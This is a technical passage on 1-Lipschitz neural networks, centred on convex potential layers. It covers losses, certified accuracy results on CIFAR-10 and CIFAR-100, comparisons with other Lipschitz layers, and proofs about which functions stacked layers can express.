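Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. For two classes and a margin M, this loss is log(1 + e^(−M)). It falls as the margin grows but contains no target for the margin. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, study a version that first multiplies the scores by a number τ, which they call the temperature:

log(1 + e^(−τM)), whose slope has the size τ/(1 + e^(τM)).

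The slope of the loss determines how strongly an image influences the next training step. At τ = 10, an image with a margin of 0.6 has only 0.5% of the influence of an image with a margin of 0. According to Singla and colleagues, this is why cross-entropy leaves small margins, since training stops enlarging an image's margin once its loss is small, even if the network could still enlarge it.

At the default τ = 1, an image with a margin of 0.6 keeps 71% of that influence. The loss is then nearly linear over the relevant margins, so training keeps enlarging the margins of easy images to the detriment of hard ones. Béthune and colleagues partly blame this default for the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks in earlier work. With a well-chosen temperature or margin, a small 1-Lipschitz network without skip connections reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

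The two accounts are compatible because the loss depends on the product of the temperature and the scale of the scores. The SOC networks that Singla and colleagues improved are trained on normalized images. Normalization makes the scores change about four times as fast, which has the same effect on the loss as setting τ = 4.

The margin loss, also called hinge loss, has an explicit target m:

max(0, m − M).

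All images with margins below the target m have the same influence on training, and those above it have none. The choice of m depends on the desired certified radius. Trockman and Kolter wanted a radius of 0.5, so they set m to √2 · 0.5 ≈ 0.71, and they confirmed earlier findings that this loss works better than cross-entropy. With m = 0.7, an image's loss reaches zero at a certified radius of 0.495, or about 126/255. The largest standard radius, 108/255, requires a margin of 0.6, so this target leaves 0.1 to spare for test images, whose margins tend to be smaller than those of training images. With last-layer normalization, the same m corresponds to other radii, down to 0.35 for two classes whose weight vectors point in opposite directions.

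Smoother alternatives use cross-entropy. According to Brau and colleagues, Tsuzuku and colleagues included the required margin in cross-entropy as an offset, and Prach and Lampert added a temperature to get higher certified accuracy at large radii. Singla and colleagues keep ordinary cross-entropy and subtract a multiple of the certified radius, but only for correctly classified images. When they subtracted the signed margin for all images, misclassified images dominated training and the certificates of the others stayed small. Together with the Householder activation, their term raised the certified accuracy of a 15-layer SOC network on CIFAR-10 by 5.81 points at 108/255 and lowered clean accuracy by 0.29 points.

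### What a larger margin costs

Two training images from different classes can both reach the margin m only if they are far enough apart. The difference between the two classes' scores must change by at least 2m, from m at one image to −m at the other. In a 1-Lipschitz network, this difference changes by at most √2 · D between images at distance D, so D must be at least √2 · m. This is 0.99 for m = 0.7 and 2.83 for m = 2. A real network needs a larger distance because its layers contract. As m increases, more pairs of images are too close for both to reach the margin. Training minimizes the average loss, so hard images may end up misclassified.

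If m is larger than every image's margin M, the margin loss equals m − M for every image, and training maximizes the average margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of classes that do not overlap, every function with the largest average margin is wrong almost half the time. But 1-Lipschitz networks can fit almost anything if the loss can be low even when margins are tiny. One of the networks they trained reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

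Meunier and colleagues trained CPL-S with m set to 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Larger values lowered clean accuracy but made certified accuracy fall much less steeply as the radius grew. Accuracy under a gradient-based attack followed the same pattern, so a larger m makes the network itself more robust as well as improving its certificates. A value of 0.7 is a compromise that suits the standard radii, but a larger value is better for certificates at a radius of 1.

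### Activations, mixed networks and batch size

The appendix of the conference version compares three activations on CIFAR-10. The ReLU figures nearly match those of CPL-M.

| Activation | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.8% | 63.1% |
| Tanh | 56.6% | 42.2% |
| Sigmoid | 52.4% | 37.4% |

The order was the same on CIFAR-100. The comparison may be unfair to the sigmoid, because the usual step of 2/‖W‖² is a quarter of the longest safe step for it. With the usual step, the eigenvalues of the layer's Jacobian lie between 0.5 and 1, so the layer can shrink differences between inputs but never reflect them. The paper does not mention adjusting the step. For tanh, the usual step is already the longest safe one because the slope is 1 at zero, but the slope falls quickly on both sides.

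Meunier and colleagues also inserted a CPL after every layer of two orthogonal networks. In a 20-layer SOC network, this lowered clean accuracy from 77.1% to 71.1% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 62.5% to 53.0%. In a Cayley network, both figures rose by 0.3 points, to 74.9% and 61.7%. That gain is too small to count as an improvement, because Trockman and Kolter's results for a narrower version of the network varied by about 0.4 points from run to run.

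Meunier and colleagues offer two explanations. SOC networks train with normalized inputs, cross-entropy and plain stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, and SOC and CPL layers each did worse under the other's recipe. The Cayley network shares the CPL recipe, but orthogonal layers work best in shallower networks. As layers are added, the accuracy of orthogonal networks levels off or falls, while that of CPL networks keeps rising.

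Reducing the batch size from 256 to 64 images raised clean accuracy slightly, from 75.6% to 76.5% for CPL-S and from 78.5% to 78.9% for CPL-XL. For CPL-XL, however, it also lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 32.4% to 31.2% and increased the time per epoch from 163 to 271 seconds. The larger batch is therefore better when certificates at large radii matter.

### A thousand layers

To test stability, Meunier and colleagues trained CPL networks with 100, 300, 500, 700 and 1000 convolutional layers and 30 channels, without batch normalization, dropout or gradient clipping. All of them trained, although the accuracy of the deepest took a few epochs to start rising. The extra depth did not improve accuracy.

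In the earlier estimate for dense layers with random weights, each layer kept about 83% of the length of a random change. A thousand such layers would divide the change by about 10⁸¹, making the network's outputs for any two images practically identical. The trained networks must therefore contract far less along the directions that matter, and their biases may be the reason. A CPL cannot approach the identity by shrinking its weights, as an ordinary residual layer can, but if its biases are negative enough, its ReLUs stay inactive and the input passes through unchanged. If many layers ended up in this state, that would also explain why depth did not help. This is a guess, because the published curves show only accuracy.

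### Fixed step sizes

The networks that Meunier and colleagues trained with a fixed h show what the Lipschitz constraint costs in accuracy.

| Fixed h | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 78.53% | 60.98% |
| 0.1 | 82.23% | 62.99% |
| 1.0 | 85.10% | 61.45% |

Raising h from 0.1 to 1.0 increases accuracy by 2.9 points on clean images and lowers it by 1.5 points under attack. These networks have no certificate, and multiplying bounds on each layer's Lipschitz constant after training would probably give a number far too large to be useful.

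CPL-M has a certified accuracy of 63.3% at the same radius. If its spectral norms are correct, this guaranteed figure is higher than the fixed-step networks' accuracy against one particular attack. The constraint lowers clean accuracy by up to 8 points compared with h = 1.0, but on this evidence it does not reduce robustness.

### Common errors

Errors that raise the Lipschitz constant above 1 make a network look more robust than it is, and only an attack or an independent bound on the constant can reveal them. Errors that shrink distances leave the certificates valid but keep margins below the target during training.

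| Error | Effect | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a standard ResNet's first convolution or its batch normalization | The constant can exceed 1 | Certified accuracy looks too good, and attacks succeed inside the certified radius |
| Overlapping pooling windows | The constant can reach 2 for 3 × 3 windows two pixels apart | The same |
| Dividing by √2 after last-layer normalization | Radii can be 1.41 times too large | Attacks succeed between classes whose weight vectors point in opposed directions |
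| Average pooling without the factor p | Distances shrink at least p-fold | The loss stays close to m |
| Setting m to the target radius instead of √2 times it | m = 0.5 aims at a radius of 0.35 | Certified accuracy drops well before the target radius |
| Treating the whole step size as a constant in backpropagation | Gradients change the scale of W, which has no effect on a ReLU layer | Weight norms drift without any gain in accuracy |
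| Not saving the power-iteration vector u with the weights | The first norm estimates after a restart are too low | The loss jumps when training resumes |
| Copying the learning rate of another layer type | Training is too slow or unstable | The network seems to lack capacity |

In one common setup, *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* uses learning rates of about 0.025 for AOL, 0.1 for SOC and 0.4 for CPL, a sixteenfold range.

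## Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

After training, one pass over CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images gives the certified accuracy at every radius:

1. Fix the step size of every layer and confirm that the whole network is 1-Lipschitz.
2. Run each test image through the network once, without random crops or flips.
3. If the network assigns the wrong label, count the image as a failure at every radius.
4. Otherwise, compute the margin and divide it by √2. With last-layer normalization, use the distances between the class weight vectors instead.
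5. For each ε, count the correctly labelled images with a certified radius of at least ε, and divide by the number of test images.

Take a test set of only four images:

| Label | Lead of the top score | Certified radius | Counts as a success at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | 0.424 | 0, 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| Correct | 0.3 | 0.212 | 0, 36/255 |
| Correct | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | none | no radius |

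The clean accuracy is 75%, and the certified accuracy is 50% at 36/255 and 25% at both 72/255 and 108/255. The fourth image doesn't count toward certified accuracy because its predicted label is wrong, even though no perturbation smaller than 0.566 changes that label.

With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 64% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Two networks tested on the same images share part of this error, so the difference between their accuracies is somewhat more reliable, but a gap of a few tenths of a point is still too small to rank them. Averaging several training runs reduces the error from randomness in training but not the error from the choice of test images.

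### Inputs divided by a standard deviation

Many image classifiers first normalize their inputs. They subtract the mean μ of each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation s. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect distances, but dividing by s does. A perturbation δ of one channel becomes δ/s, so a perturbation of total size ε can grow to ε/s_min, where s_min is the smallest of the three standard deviations. If the rest of the network is 1-Lipschitz, the network as a function of pixel values therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s_min, and the certified radius is

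s_min · margin / √2.

The standard deviations of the CIFAR-10 channels are about 0.247, 0.243 and 0.262, so the smallest is s ≈ 0.243. A margin of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.243 · 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.103, or about 26/255, and the image no longer counts as certified even at 36/255. Omitting s makes the reported radius about four times too large. Published code contains a second set of CIFAR-10 values, near 0.20, so the certifier has to take s from the network's own preprocessing.

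Normalization does not by itself make a network less robust, because training can produce margins about four times as large on the stretched inputs. The bound is slightly loose, however, because it uses the smallest of the three divisors for all channels. The channel divided by 0.262 stretches perturbations about 7% less than that divisor would. Using one divisor for all three channels avoids this.

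### The original results

Meunier and colleagues compared four sizes of CPL network with Cayley and SOC networks. All accuracies are percentages, and each CPL figure is the mean of three training runs. The number after SOC is the number of layers.

| Network | Seconds per epoch | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-S | 21.9 | 75.6 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 32.2 |
| CPL-M | 40.0 | 76.8 | 63.3 | 47.5 | 32.5 |
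| CPL-L | 93.4 | 77.7 | 63.9 | 48.1 | 32.9 |
| CPL-XL | 163 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| Cayley | 30.8 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC-10 | 33.4 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 45.0 | 29.5 |
| SOC-20 | 52.2 | 78.0 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| SOC+-20 | not available | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |

SOC+ is the SOC network with three additions from Singla and colleagues: the Householder activation, last-layer normalization and a loss term that rewards large certified radii.

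CPL-XL has the highest clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255. At 108/255, SOC+-20's certified accuracy is 3 points higher than CPL-XL's. Scaling from CPL-S to CPL-XL adds 2.9 points of clean accuracy but only 0.8 points of certified accuracy at 108/255, and it increases the training time for 200 epochs from 73 minutes to about nine hours.

On CIFAR-100, CPL-XL reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 33.4%, 20.9% and 12.6% certified accuracy at the three radii. These results were better than Cayley's (43.3% clean; 29.2%, 18.8% and 11.0% certified) but worse than SOC-20's (48.3% clean; 34.4%, 22.7% and 14.2% certified).

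The comparison was unequal in several ways. The architectures differ, which Meunier and colleagues argue is necessary because the layers are so different. CPL-XL has 236 million parameters, while SOC-20 has 27 million and the Cayley network 21 million. The SOC networks kept their own training recipe, which uses cross-entropy instead of the margin loss. The SOC+ figures come from the paper by Singla and colleagues, whose code was not yet public.

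The choice of loss may explain part of the CPL's lead over SOC. CPL-XL is ahead of SOC-20 by 0.5 points on clean images and by 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 points at the three radii. One would expect a loss with an explicit target margin to produce a lead that grows with the radius, whatever the layer.

Comparing CPL-S with Cayley is fairer, because the two share a training recipe and take similar time per epoch. CPL-S scores 1.0 point higher on clean images and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 points higher at the three radii. The layer may therefore give a small advantage at small radii, but there is no sign of one at 108/255.

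Retraining can also shift the results by almost a percentage point. In the experiment that mixes CPLs with orthogonal layers, the plain SOC-20 network has a clean accuracy of 77.1% instead of 78.0%.

### The gap between attacks and certificates

The CPL networks did much better under attack. Meunier and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a short way in the direction that increases the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball of radius ε around the original. With ten steps and ε = 0.8, CPL-S kept over 10 points more accuracy than SOC-10 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the gain was about 10 points at ε = 0.6. For comparison, CPL-S leads SOC-10 by only 2.7 points in certified accuracy at 108/255.

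Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. A wide gap between the two can mean that the certificates are too conservative or that the attack missed adversarial examples.

Meunier and colleagues suggest that the certified radii are too small because CPLs, unlike Cayley and SOC layers, can shrink distances, which puts the network's effective Lipschitz constant below 1.

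The network's rate of change near the test images matters more here than its overall Lipschitz constant, which may still be 1 because of other regions. Brau and colleagues explain this for two classes. The largest possible certificate at a point is the distance to the decision boundary, and the gradient of this distance has length 1 almost everywhere. If the difference between the two scores is 1-Lipschitz but its gradient is shorter than 1, the difference grows more slowly than the distance, and the certificate underestimates the distance. The certificate would equal the distance if the score difference were the signed distance to the boundary.

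We can test the suggestion with a stronger attack, which should close much of the gap if PGD was too weak. The appendix of the conference version contains results for AutoAttack, an ensemble of several attacks that needs no tuning. For the CIFAR-10 network with ReLU, the accuracies are:

- clean: 76.8%
- under PGD: 72.6%
- under AutoAttack: 71.3%
- certified: 63.1%

Meunier and colleagues do not state the radius for these figures, but the certified accuracy is almost the same as CPL-M's at 36/255. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack narrows the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy from 9.5 points to 8.2, so PGD's weakness explains only a small part of the gap, unless AutoAttack also misses many adversarial examples.

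These figures also give a rough estimate of how loose the certificates are. AutoAttack lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points, while the certificates allow a drop of up to 13.7. If certified accuracy falls roughly linearly between radius 0 and 36/255, a 5.5-point drop corresponds to a certified radius of about 15/255. The margins near the test images would then change at about 40% of the worst-case rate used in the certificates.

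The evidence is weaker at ε = 0.8, where a ten-step attack has a larger ball to search and Meunier and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for CPL-S or SOC-10. The closest available evidence is for SLL, which has the same residual form. Araujo and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their SLL networks before correcting their code, and the largest network kept 60.2% accuracy at ε = 108/255 and 39.4% at ε = 1. The corrected networks have certified accuracies of about 47% and 21% at these radii. The gaps of 13 and 18 points are only approximate because they compare different networks, but they suggest that a wide gap can persist at large radii even under a strong attack.

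The loss is a third possible cause of the difference between CPL-S and SOC-10, since SOC-10 was trained without a target margin. But it can't explain the whole difference, because Meunier and colleagues report a large gain over all the other methods they plotted, including Cayley, which used the same loss as the CPL.

On balance, the evidence at the small radius favours contraction, but it does not show how much of the 10-point lead at ε = 0.8 would remain under a stronger attack. Running AutoAttack on both networks at that radius would answer this, and measuring the gradient of the margin at the test images would show how loose the certificates are. A user who needs a guarantee can rely only on the certified accuracy, even if the CPL networks are as robust as they look.

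### The comparison with AOL and SLL

Araujo and colleagues compared CPL-XL with AOL and with their own SLL, but they copied the CPL figures from the original paper instead of retraining the network. The SLL figures below are the corrected ones from their erratum, for the version that computes the scales with exponentials.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
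| CPL-XL | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | not available |
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |

Among the eight kinds of network in the full CIFAR-10 comparison, CPL ranks first on clean accuracy and, with the corrected SLL figures, second at 36/255. The three networks discussed above are within one percentage point of one another at that radius. CPL drops to fourth of seven at both 72/255 and 108/255, and it trails AOL by 16 points at 108/255.

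The correction mattered most at large radii. The original SLL X-Large figures were 65.8% at 36/255, 51.3% at 108/255 and 27.3% at ε = 1, which put SLL ahead of AOL at every radius. In the corrected results, SLL is ahead only at 36/255.

Much of the CPL's deficit at large radii probably comes from training. Araujo and colleagues trained SLL for 1000 epochs instead of 200 and used Prach and Lampert's cross-entropy loss with an offset. Their offset of 1.5 · √2 ≈ 2.12 corresponds to a certified radius of 1.5, about three times the radius corresponding to the CPL's target margin of 0.7.

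Araujo and colleagues also trained SLL X-Large with other offsets. Raising the offset from √2 to 2√2 lowered clean accuracy from 75.3% to 71.6% and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 1.1 points, but it raised certified accuracy by 4.7 points at 108/255 and by 13.3 points at ε = 1. These certificates predate the correction, so the sizes of the changes are unreliable, but their direction agrees with what Meunier and colleagues found when they raised the CPL's target margin. A CPL with an offset this large would probably lose clean accuracy and gain certified accuracy at 108/255, although Araujo and colleagues did not train one.

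The CIFAR-100 results are harder to attribute to this trade-off. The corrected SLL X-Large and CPL-XL both have 47.8% clean accuracy, but SLL has higher certified accuracy at every radius, for example 36.7% against 33.4% at 36/255 and 22.2% against 12.6% at 108/255. Either SLL is the better layer on this dataset, or the additional epochs and different loss improved the network without lowering its clean accuracy.

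### Equal training time

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, removed most of these differences by putting seven kinds of layer into the same convolutional architecture and training them with the same loss and optimizer. Because the layers differ greatly in speed, they fixed the training time instead of the number of epochs, at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU. They tried 16 random settings of learning rate and weight decay for every combination of layer, model size and dataset, and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on validation images.

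Prach and colleagues subtracted the mean from the inputs but did not divide by the standard deviation, so the certificates need no correction for it. Their CPL networks differed slightly from those in the original paper. They added a MaxMin activation after each layer because they had found in preliminary experiments that this improved both CPL and SLL.

The *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024) ranks the 27 CIFAR-10 models by certified accuracy. SOC models with about 25 and 100 million parameters come first and second, and CPL models with about 100 and 25 million parameters come third and fourth. The smaller CPL models come sixth and tenth. The differences are moderate, since the whole plot covers about 15 percentage points.

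| Layer | Best place among 27 models | Epochs in 2 hours, 25 million parameters | Epochs in 2 hours, 100 million parameters | Training memory for activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 1 | 201 | 77 | 5 |
| CPL | 3 | 522 | 194 | 3 |
| LOT | 5 | 11 | not run | 3 |
| SLL | 9 | 353 | 79 | 3 |
| AOL | 13 | 367 | 83 | 1 |
| BCOP | 14 | 94 | 24 | 1 |
| Cayley | 16 | 70 | 17 | 2.5 |

The last column gives memory use as a multiple of an ordinary convolution's, based on a theoretical analysis. LOT is an orthogonal layer that computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) from a trainable matrix V.

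CPL is the fastest of the seven layers at both model sizes. At 100 million parameters, it completes more than twice as many epochs as any other layer. Each CPL runs two convolutions and one power iteration, and the computation for both grows with the square of the number of channels, as in an ordinary convolution. SOC also avoids the cubic growth of the other methods, but it runs about five convolutions per layer during training and twelve afterwards.

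Batch size affects memory use the most. A 3 × 3 layer with 64 channels, a 32 × 32 feature map and a batch of 256 images holds 16.8 million values, or 67 megabytes in 32-bit precision. Based on the multiples in the table, CPL needs about 200 megabytes to train this layer and SOC about 335. After training, a CPL needs no more memory than an ordinary convolution, because the program can discard intermediate results.

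In these results, CPL is ahead of SLL at 36/255, whereas SLL led by 0.4 points in Araujo and colleagues' figures. AOL is also well below CPL, although it leads clearly at 108/255 in the earlier comparison. The change of loss and the shorter training both contribute to these differences. Prach and colleagues set the offset to 2√2 · 36/255 ≈ 0.40, which suits small radii, and selected every setting for that radius. Their ranking therefore supports CPL as a fast layer for certificates at 36/255 but does not show which layer is best at 108/255.

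The appendix also describes a simple test for certificates, which measures the average squared distance of a layer's features from their mean over a batch of images. In a 1-Lipschitz network, this distance cannot grow from one layer to the next. Like an attack, the test can refute a claimed bound but cannot prove one. The distance did grow in the published implementation of ECO, another orthogonal convolution, and power iteration confirmed that individual layers had Lipschitz constants other than 1, so Prach and colleagues left ECO out of the comparison.

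### Results from 2025 and 2026

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, collected CIFAR-10 results for networks that train without generated images. This table adds CPL-XL's successors to the figures above:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-XL | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
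| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

Of the ten networks in their comparison, CPL-XL now ranks fifth on clean accuracy, sixth at 36/255 and ninth at the two larger radii. AOL's 49.0% is still the highest figure at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is much lower. The CPL row still uses the original results from Meunier and colleagues, so these rankings compare a 2021 network with networks that use later training methods as well as later layers.

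BRONet (Lai et al., 2025) uses block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers. A block reflector is the matrix I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses every direction in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. If the columns are orthonormal, this matrix is the Jacobian of a CPL with W = V and all neurons active. Unlike the CPL, the BRO layer preserves all distances and is linear, so it needs a separate activation.

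LipNeXt also uses orthogonal matrices, but trains them directly instead of computing them from unconstrained weights as Cayley and SOC do. Each training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another using the first few terms of a matrix exponential, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error. The network replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels. Hu and colleagues prove that, with circular padding, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so the convolution is a shift, possibly with a sign change. The activation takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. The absolute value is a one-dimensional CPL with W = −1 and no bias.

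The highest figures come from training with extra images generated by a diffusion model. With these images, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% certified accuracy at the three radii. That is 17.3 points above CPL-XL at 36/255 and 22.8 points above at 108/255. Hu and colleagues present these as the best results to date for deterministic ℓ2 certificates.

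### Layer, data, size and loss

The table lists comparisons that change one of these factors and keep the others roughly fixed, with the effect of each on certified accuracy in percentage points.

| Change | At 36/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images, BRO network with 68 million parameters | +7.7 | +12.0 |
| Generated images, LipNeXt with 256 million parameters | +6.0 | +11.6 |
| LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters, no generated images | +2.0 | −2.6 |
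| LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters, with generated images | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| Best instead of worst of seven methods, with generated images | +1.9 | +2.3 |
| SLL loss offset from √2 to 2√2, before the correction | −1.1 | +4.7 |

The additional images have by far the largest effect, and they also determine whether a larger network helps. Without them, enlarging LipNeXt raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowers certified accuracy at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training images while its robustness on new images declines.

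The row on seven methods uses results from Lai and colleagues, who trained networks with 59 to 83 million parameters on the generated images. The methods include Cayley, SOC, LOT, SLL and BRO, and a network trained with a penalty on its Lipschitz bound instead of a fixed bound. BRO does best at both radii, but the choice of method matters much less than the additional data.

Data and size don't fully explain the gap in accuracy. The small LipNeXt has about a quarter of CPL-XL's parameters and was trained without generated images, but its certified accuracy is 6.8 points higher at 36/255 and 12.9 points higher at 108/255. The two models differ in layers, architecture and loss, and the published results don't separate the effects of these differences. In the comparison with equal training time, where only the layer changed, CPL scored just below SOC. This suggests that the architecture and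 training methods account for a good part of the gap.

None of the networks trained with generated images uses CPLs. The most similar layer among them is SLL. An SLL network with 83 million parameters, trained with generated images, reached 85.6% clean accuracy and 76.8%, 66.0% and 53.3% certified accuracy at the three radii. At 36/255, its certified accuracy is 12.0 points higher than that of the corrected SLL X-Large, which is almost three times as large, and 1.5 points lower than BRO's. If a CPL network gained as much from the same data and training, its certified accuracy at 36/255 would rise from 64.4% to about 76%.

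## Which functions stacked layers can represent

Stacked CPLs may be unable to compute the functions that a good classifier needs, which could explain part of the accuracy gap between CPL networks and newer ones. Meunier and colleagues wrote that their models may not express all 1-Lipschitz functions and that the question is difficult even for linear maps. The linear case is easy for dense layers, since three of them can represent any 1-Lipschitz linear map. The nonlinear case is harder, and the main theorems about it do not quite cover the networks that people train.

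### One layer is a gradient

An Euler step down a potential f is itself the gradient of a function:

x − h∇f(x) = ∇(½‖x‖² − hf(x)).

A single Euler step x − h∇f(x) is the gradient of ½‖x‖² − hf, so its Jacobian is symmetric wherever it exists. Conversely, if ∇ψ is any 1-Lipschitz gradient, then f = ½‖x‖² − ψ is convex and 2-smooth, and one step with h = 1 gives ∇ψ. Single 1-Lipschitz Euler steps therefore represent exactly the 1-Lipschitz gradient maps. A single convex potential layer (CPL) covers only part of this class, because its potential has to be a sum of one-variable functions of wᵢᵀx + bᵢ.

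A single convex potential layer is the gradient of a scalar function, so it cannot represent the quarter turn of the plane, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁). The quarter turn is not a gradient because its matrix, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), is not symmetric. A single layer cannot approximate it closely either. The integral of a gradient around a closed loop is zero, whereas the integral of the quarter turn around the unit circle is 2π. Since the circle has length 2π, the layer must differ from the quarter turn by at least 1 somewhere on it, however many neurons the layer has. No layer therefore has a smaller maximum error on the circle than the map that sends every point to the origin, whose error is exactly 1.

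### Rotating with two layers

Two stacked layers can represent a rotation, because a product of symmetric matrices need not be symmetric. Reflecting along (0, 1) flips the sign of the second coordinate, and reflecting along (1, −1)/√2 swaps the two coordinates. Applied in this order, the reflections send (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, −x₂) and then to (−x₂, x₁), which is a quarter turn.

With the identity as activation, a CPL whose W is a single unit vector u is exactly the reflection I − 2uuᵀ. A ReLU neuron reflects only the points on its active side, but a large bias can put all inputs on that side. If every input has length at most R and the bias β is at least R, then uᵀx + β is never negative, and the layer computes

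x ↦ (I − 2uuᵀ)x − 2βu.

A layer can reflect the ball of inputs across a hyperplane that does not cut through it. Two such layers can turn the unit disc by 90 degrees while also moving it two units to the left. The neuron in the first layer needs a bias of 1, and the neuron in the second needs none. The first layer sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, −x₂ − 2), and the second sends that to (−x₂ − 2, x₁).

Biases can correct for such shifts. If a layer's inputs are shifted by a vector t, replacing its bias b with b − Wᵀt gives the usual output, also shifted by t. A bias added after the last layer then removes the shift.

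A single ReLU layer cannot reverse a direction u on the whole space. The neurons active far out on the positive side would have to use the entire step-size limit, and so would a different set of neurons active far out on the negative side, which together takes twice what the limit allows. Two opposite neurons u/√2 and −u/√2 without biases give x − u(uᵀx), which removes the component along u. More generally, Murari and colleagues prove that one ReLU layer can multiply every input by any symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1.

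### Short steps cannot rotate

Both reflections rely on the eigenvalue −1, which only the longest step, h = 2/L, can reach. If h is at most 1/L in every layer, a stack cannot compute any rotation except the identity. The eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian then lie between 0 and 1, so its determinant, the factor by which the layer multiplies volumes, is at most 1. The determinant equals 1 only if every eigenvalue is 1, which makes the Jacobian the identity. Because determinants multiply along a stack and a rotation preserves volume, every layer in a stack that computed a rotation would have the identity as its Jacobian, and so would the whole stack.

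The same holds for the exact flow of a convex potential. The log-determinant of the flow's Jacobian falls at a rate equal to the trace of the potential's Hessian. Since the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, its trace is zero only if the Hessian is zero.

Adding depth doesn't help. For any stack of steps with h ≤ 1/L and overall Jacobian J,

‖I − J‖ ≤ log(1/det J),

because each layer's Jacobian differs from I by at most 1 minus its determinant. A stack that preserves nearly all volume therefore turns almost nothing. Steps between 1/L and 2/L cannot rotate exactly either, though they come close as h approaches the limit. The effect is easiest to see in one dimension, where a step with h ≤ 1/L never changes the order of two numbers, so no stack of such steps computes −|x|.

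Padding with zeros removes the obstacle. A point x of the plane becomes (x, 0) in four dimensions. Projecting it successively onto the planes of points (cos θ · x, sin θ · x), with θ rising from 0 to 90 degrees in 50 equal steps, carries it almost to (0, x). Projecting in the same way onto the planes of points (sin θ · Rx, cos θ · x), where R is the quarter turn, then carries (0, x) almost to (Rx, 0). Each projection is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues 0 and 1, so a step with h = 1/L can compute it. Together, the hundred layers shrink every length by the same 5%, and using more layers reduces the shrinkage. The determinant argument no longer applies, because the layers collapse only directions that carry no information about x.

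### The claim about linear maps

In Appendix C.3, Meunier and colleagues consider products of symmetric matrices with norm at most 1, which are the linear maps that a stack of Euler steps can produce. They state that some matrices with norm at most 1 are not such products for any number of factors, and conclude that no stack of linear convex potential steps can approximate the corresponding maps. The conference version repeats the claim.

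The claim is false, because every d × d matrix A with ‖A‖ ≤ 1 is a product of at most 2d + 1 symmetric matrices of norm at most 1. A has a singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with the singular values as entries. Σ is symmetric and has norm at most 1. U and Vᵀ are each a product of at most d reflections, which are symmetric and have norm 1. To factor an orthogonal matrix Q into reflections, let e₁ be the first coordinate vector. If Qe₁ differs from e₁, reflecting along Qe₁ − e₁ sends Qe₁ to e₁. The same step can then be repeated in the other d − 1 dimensions.

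Far fewer factors suffice, because every A with ‖A‖ ≤ 1 is a product of three symmetric matrices of norm at most 1, whatever the dimension. The singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ gives A = QP, where Q = UVᵀ is orthogonal and P = VΣVᵀ is symmetric with norm at most 1. In a suitable orthonormal basis, Q is block diagonal, and its blocks are plane rotations and single entries of 1 or −1. Each plane rotation is a product of two reflections, as in the quarter turn. We can collect the first reflection of every plane in one matrix and the second in another, so Q is a product of two symmetric orthogonal matrices, and P is the third factor.

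The appendix cites a question on MathOverflow, a forum for mathematicians, instead of giving a proof. Judging by its title, the question is about writing a real matrix as a product of two Hermitian matrices (symmetric, if their entries are real). Using only two factors, each with a limited norm, is a different problem from the one in the appendix, and the construction above does not solve it.

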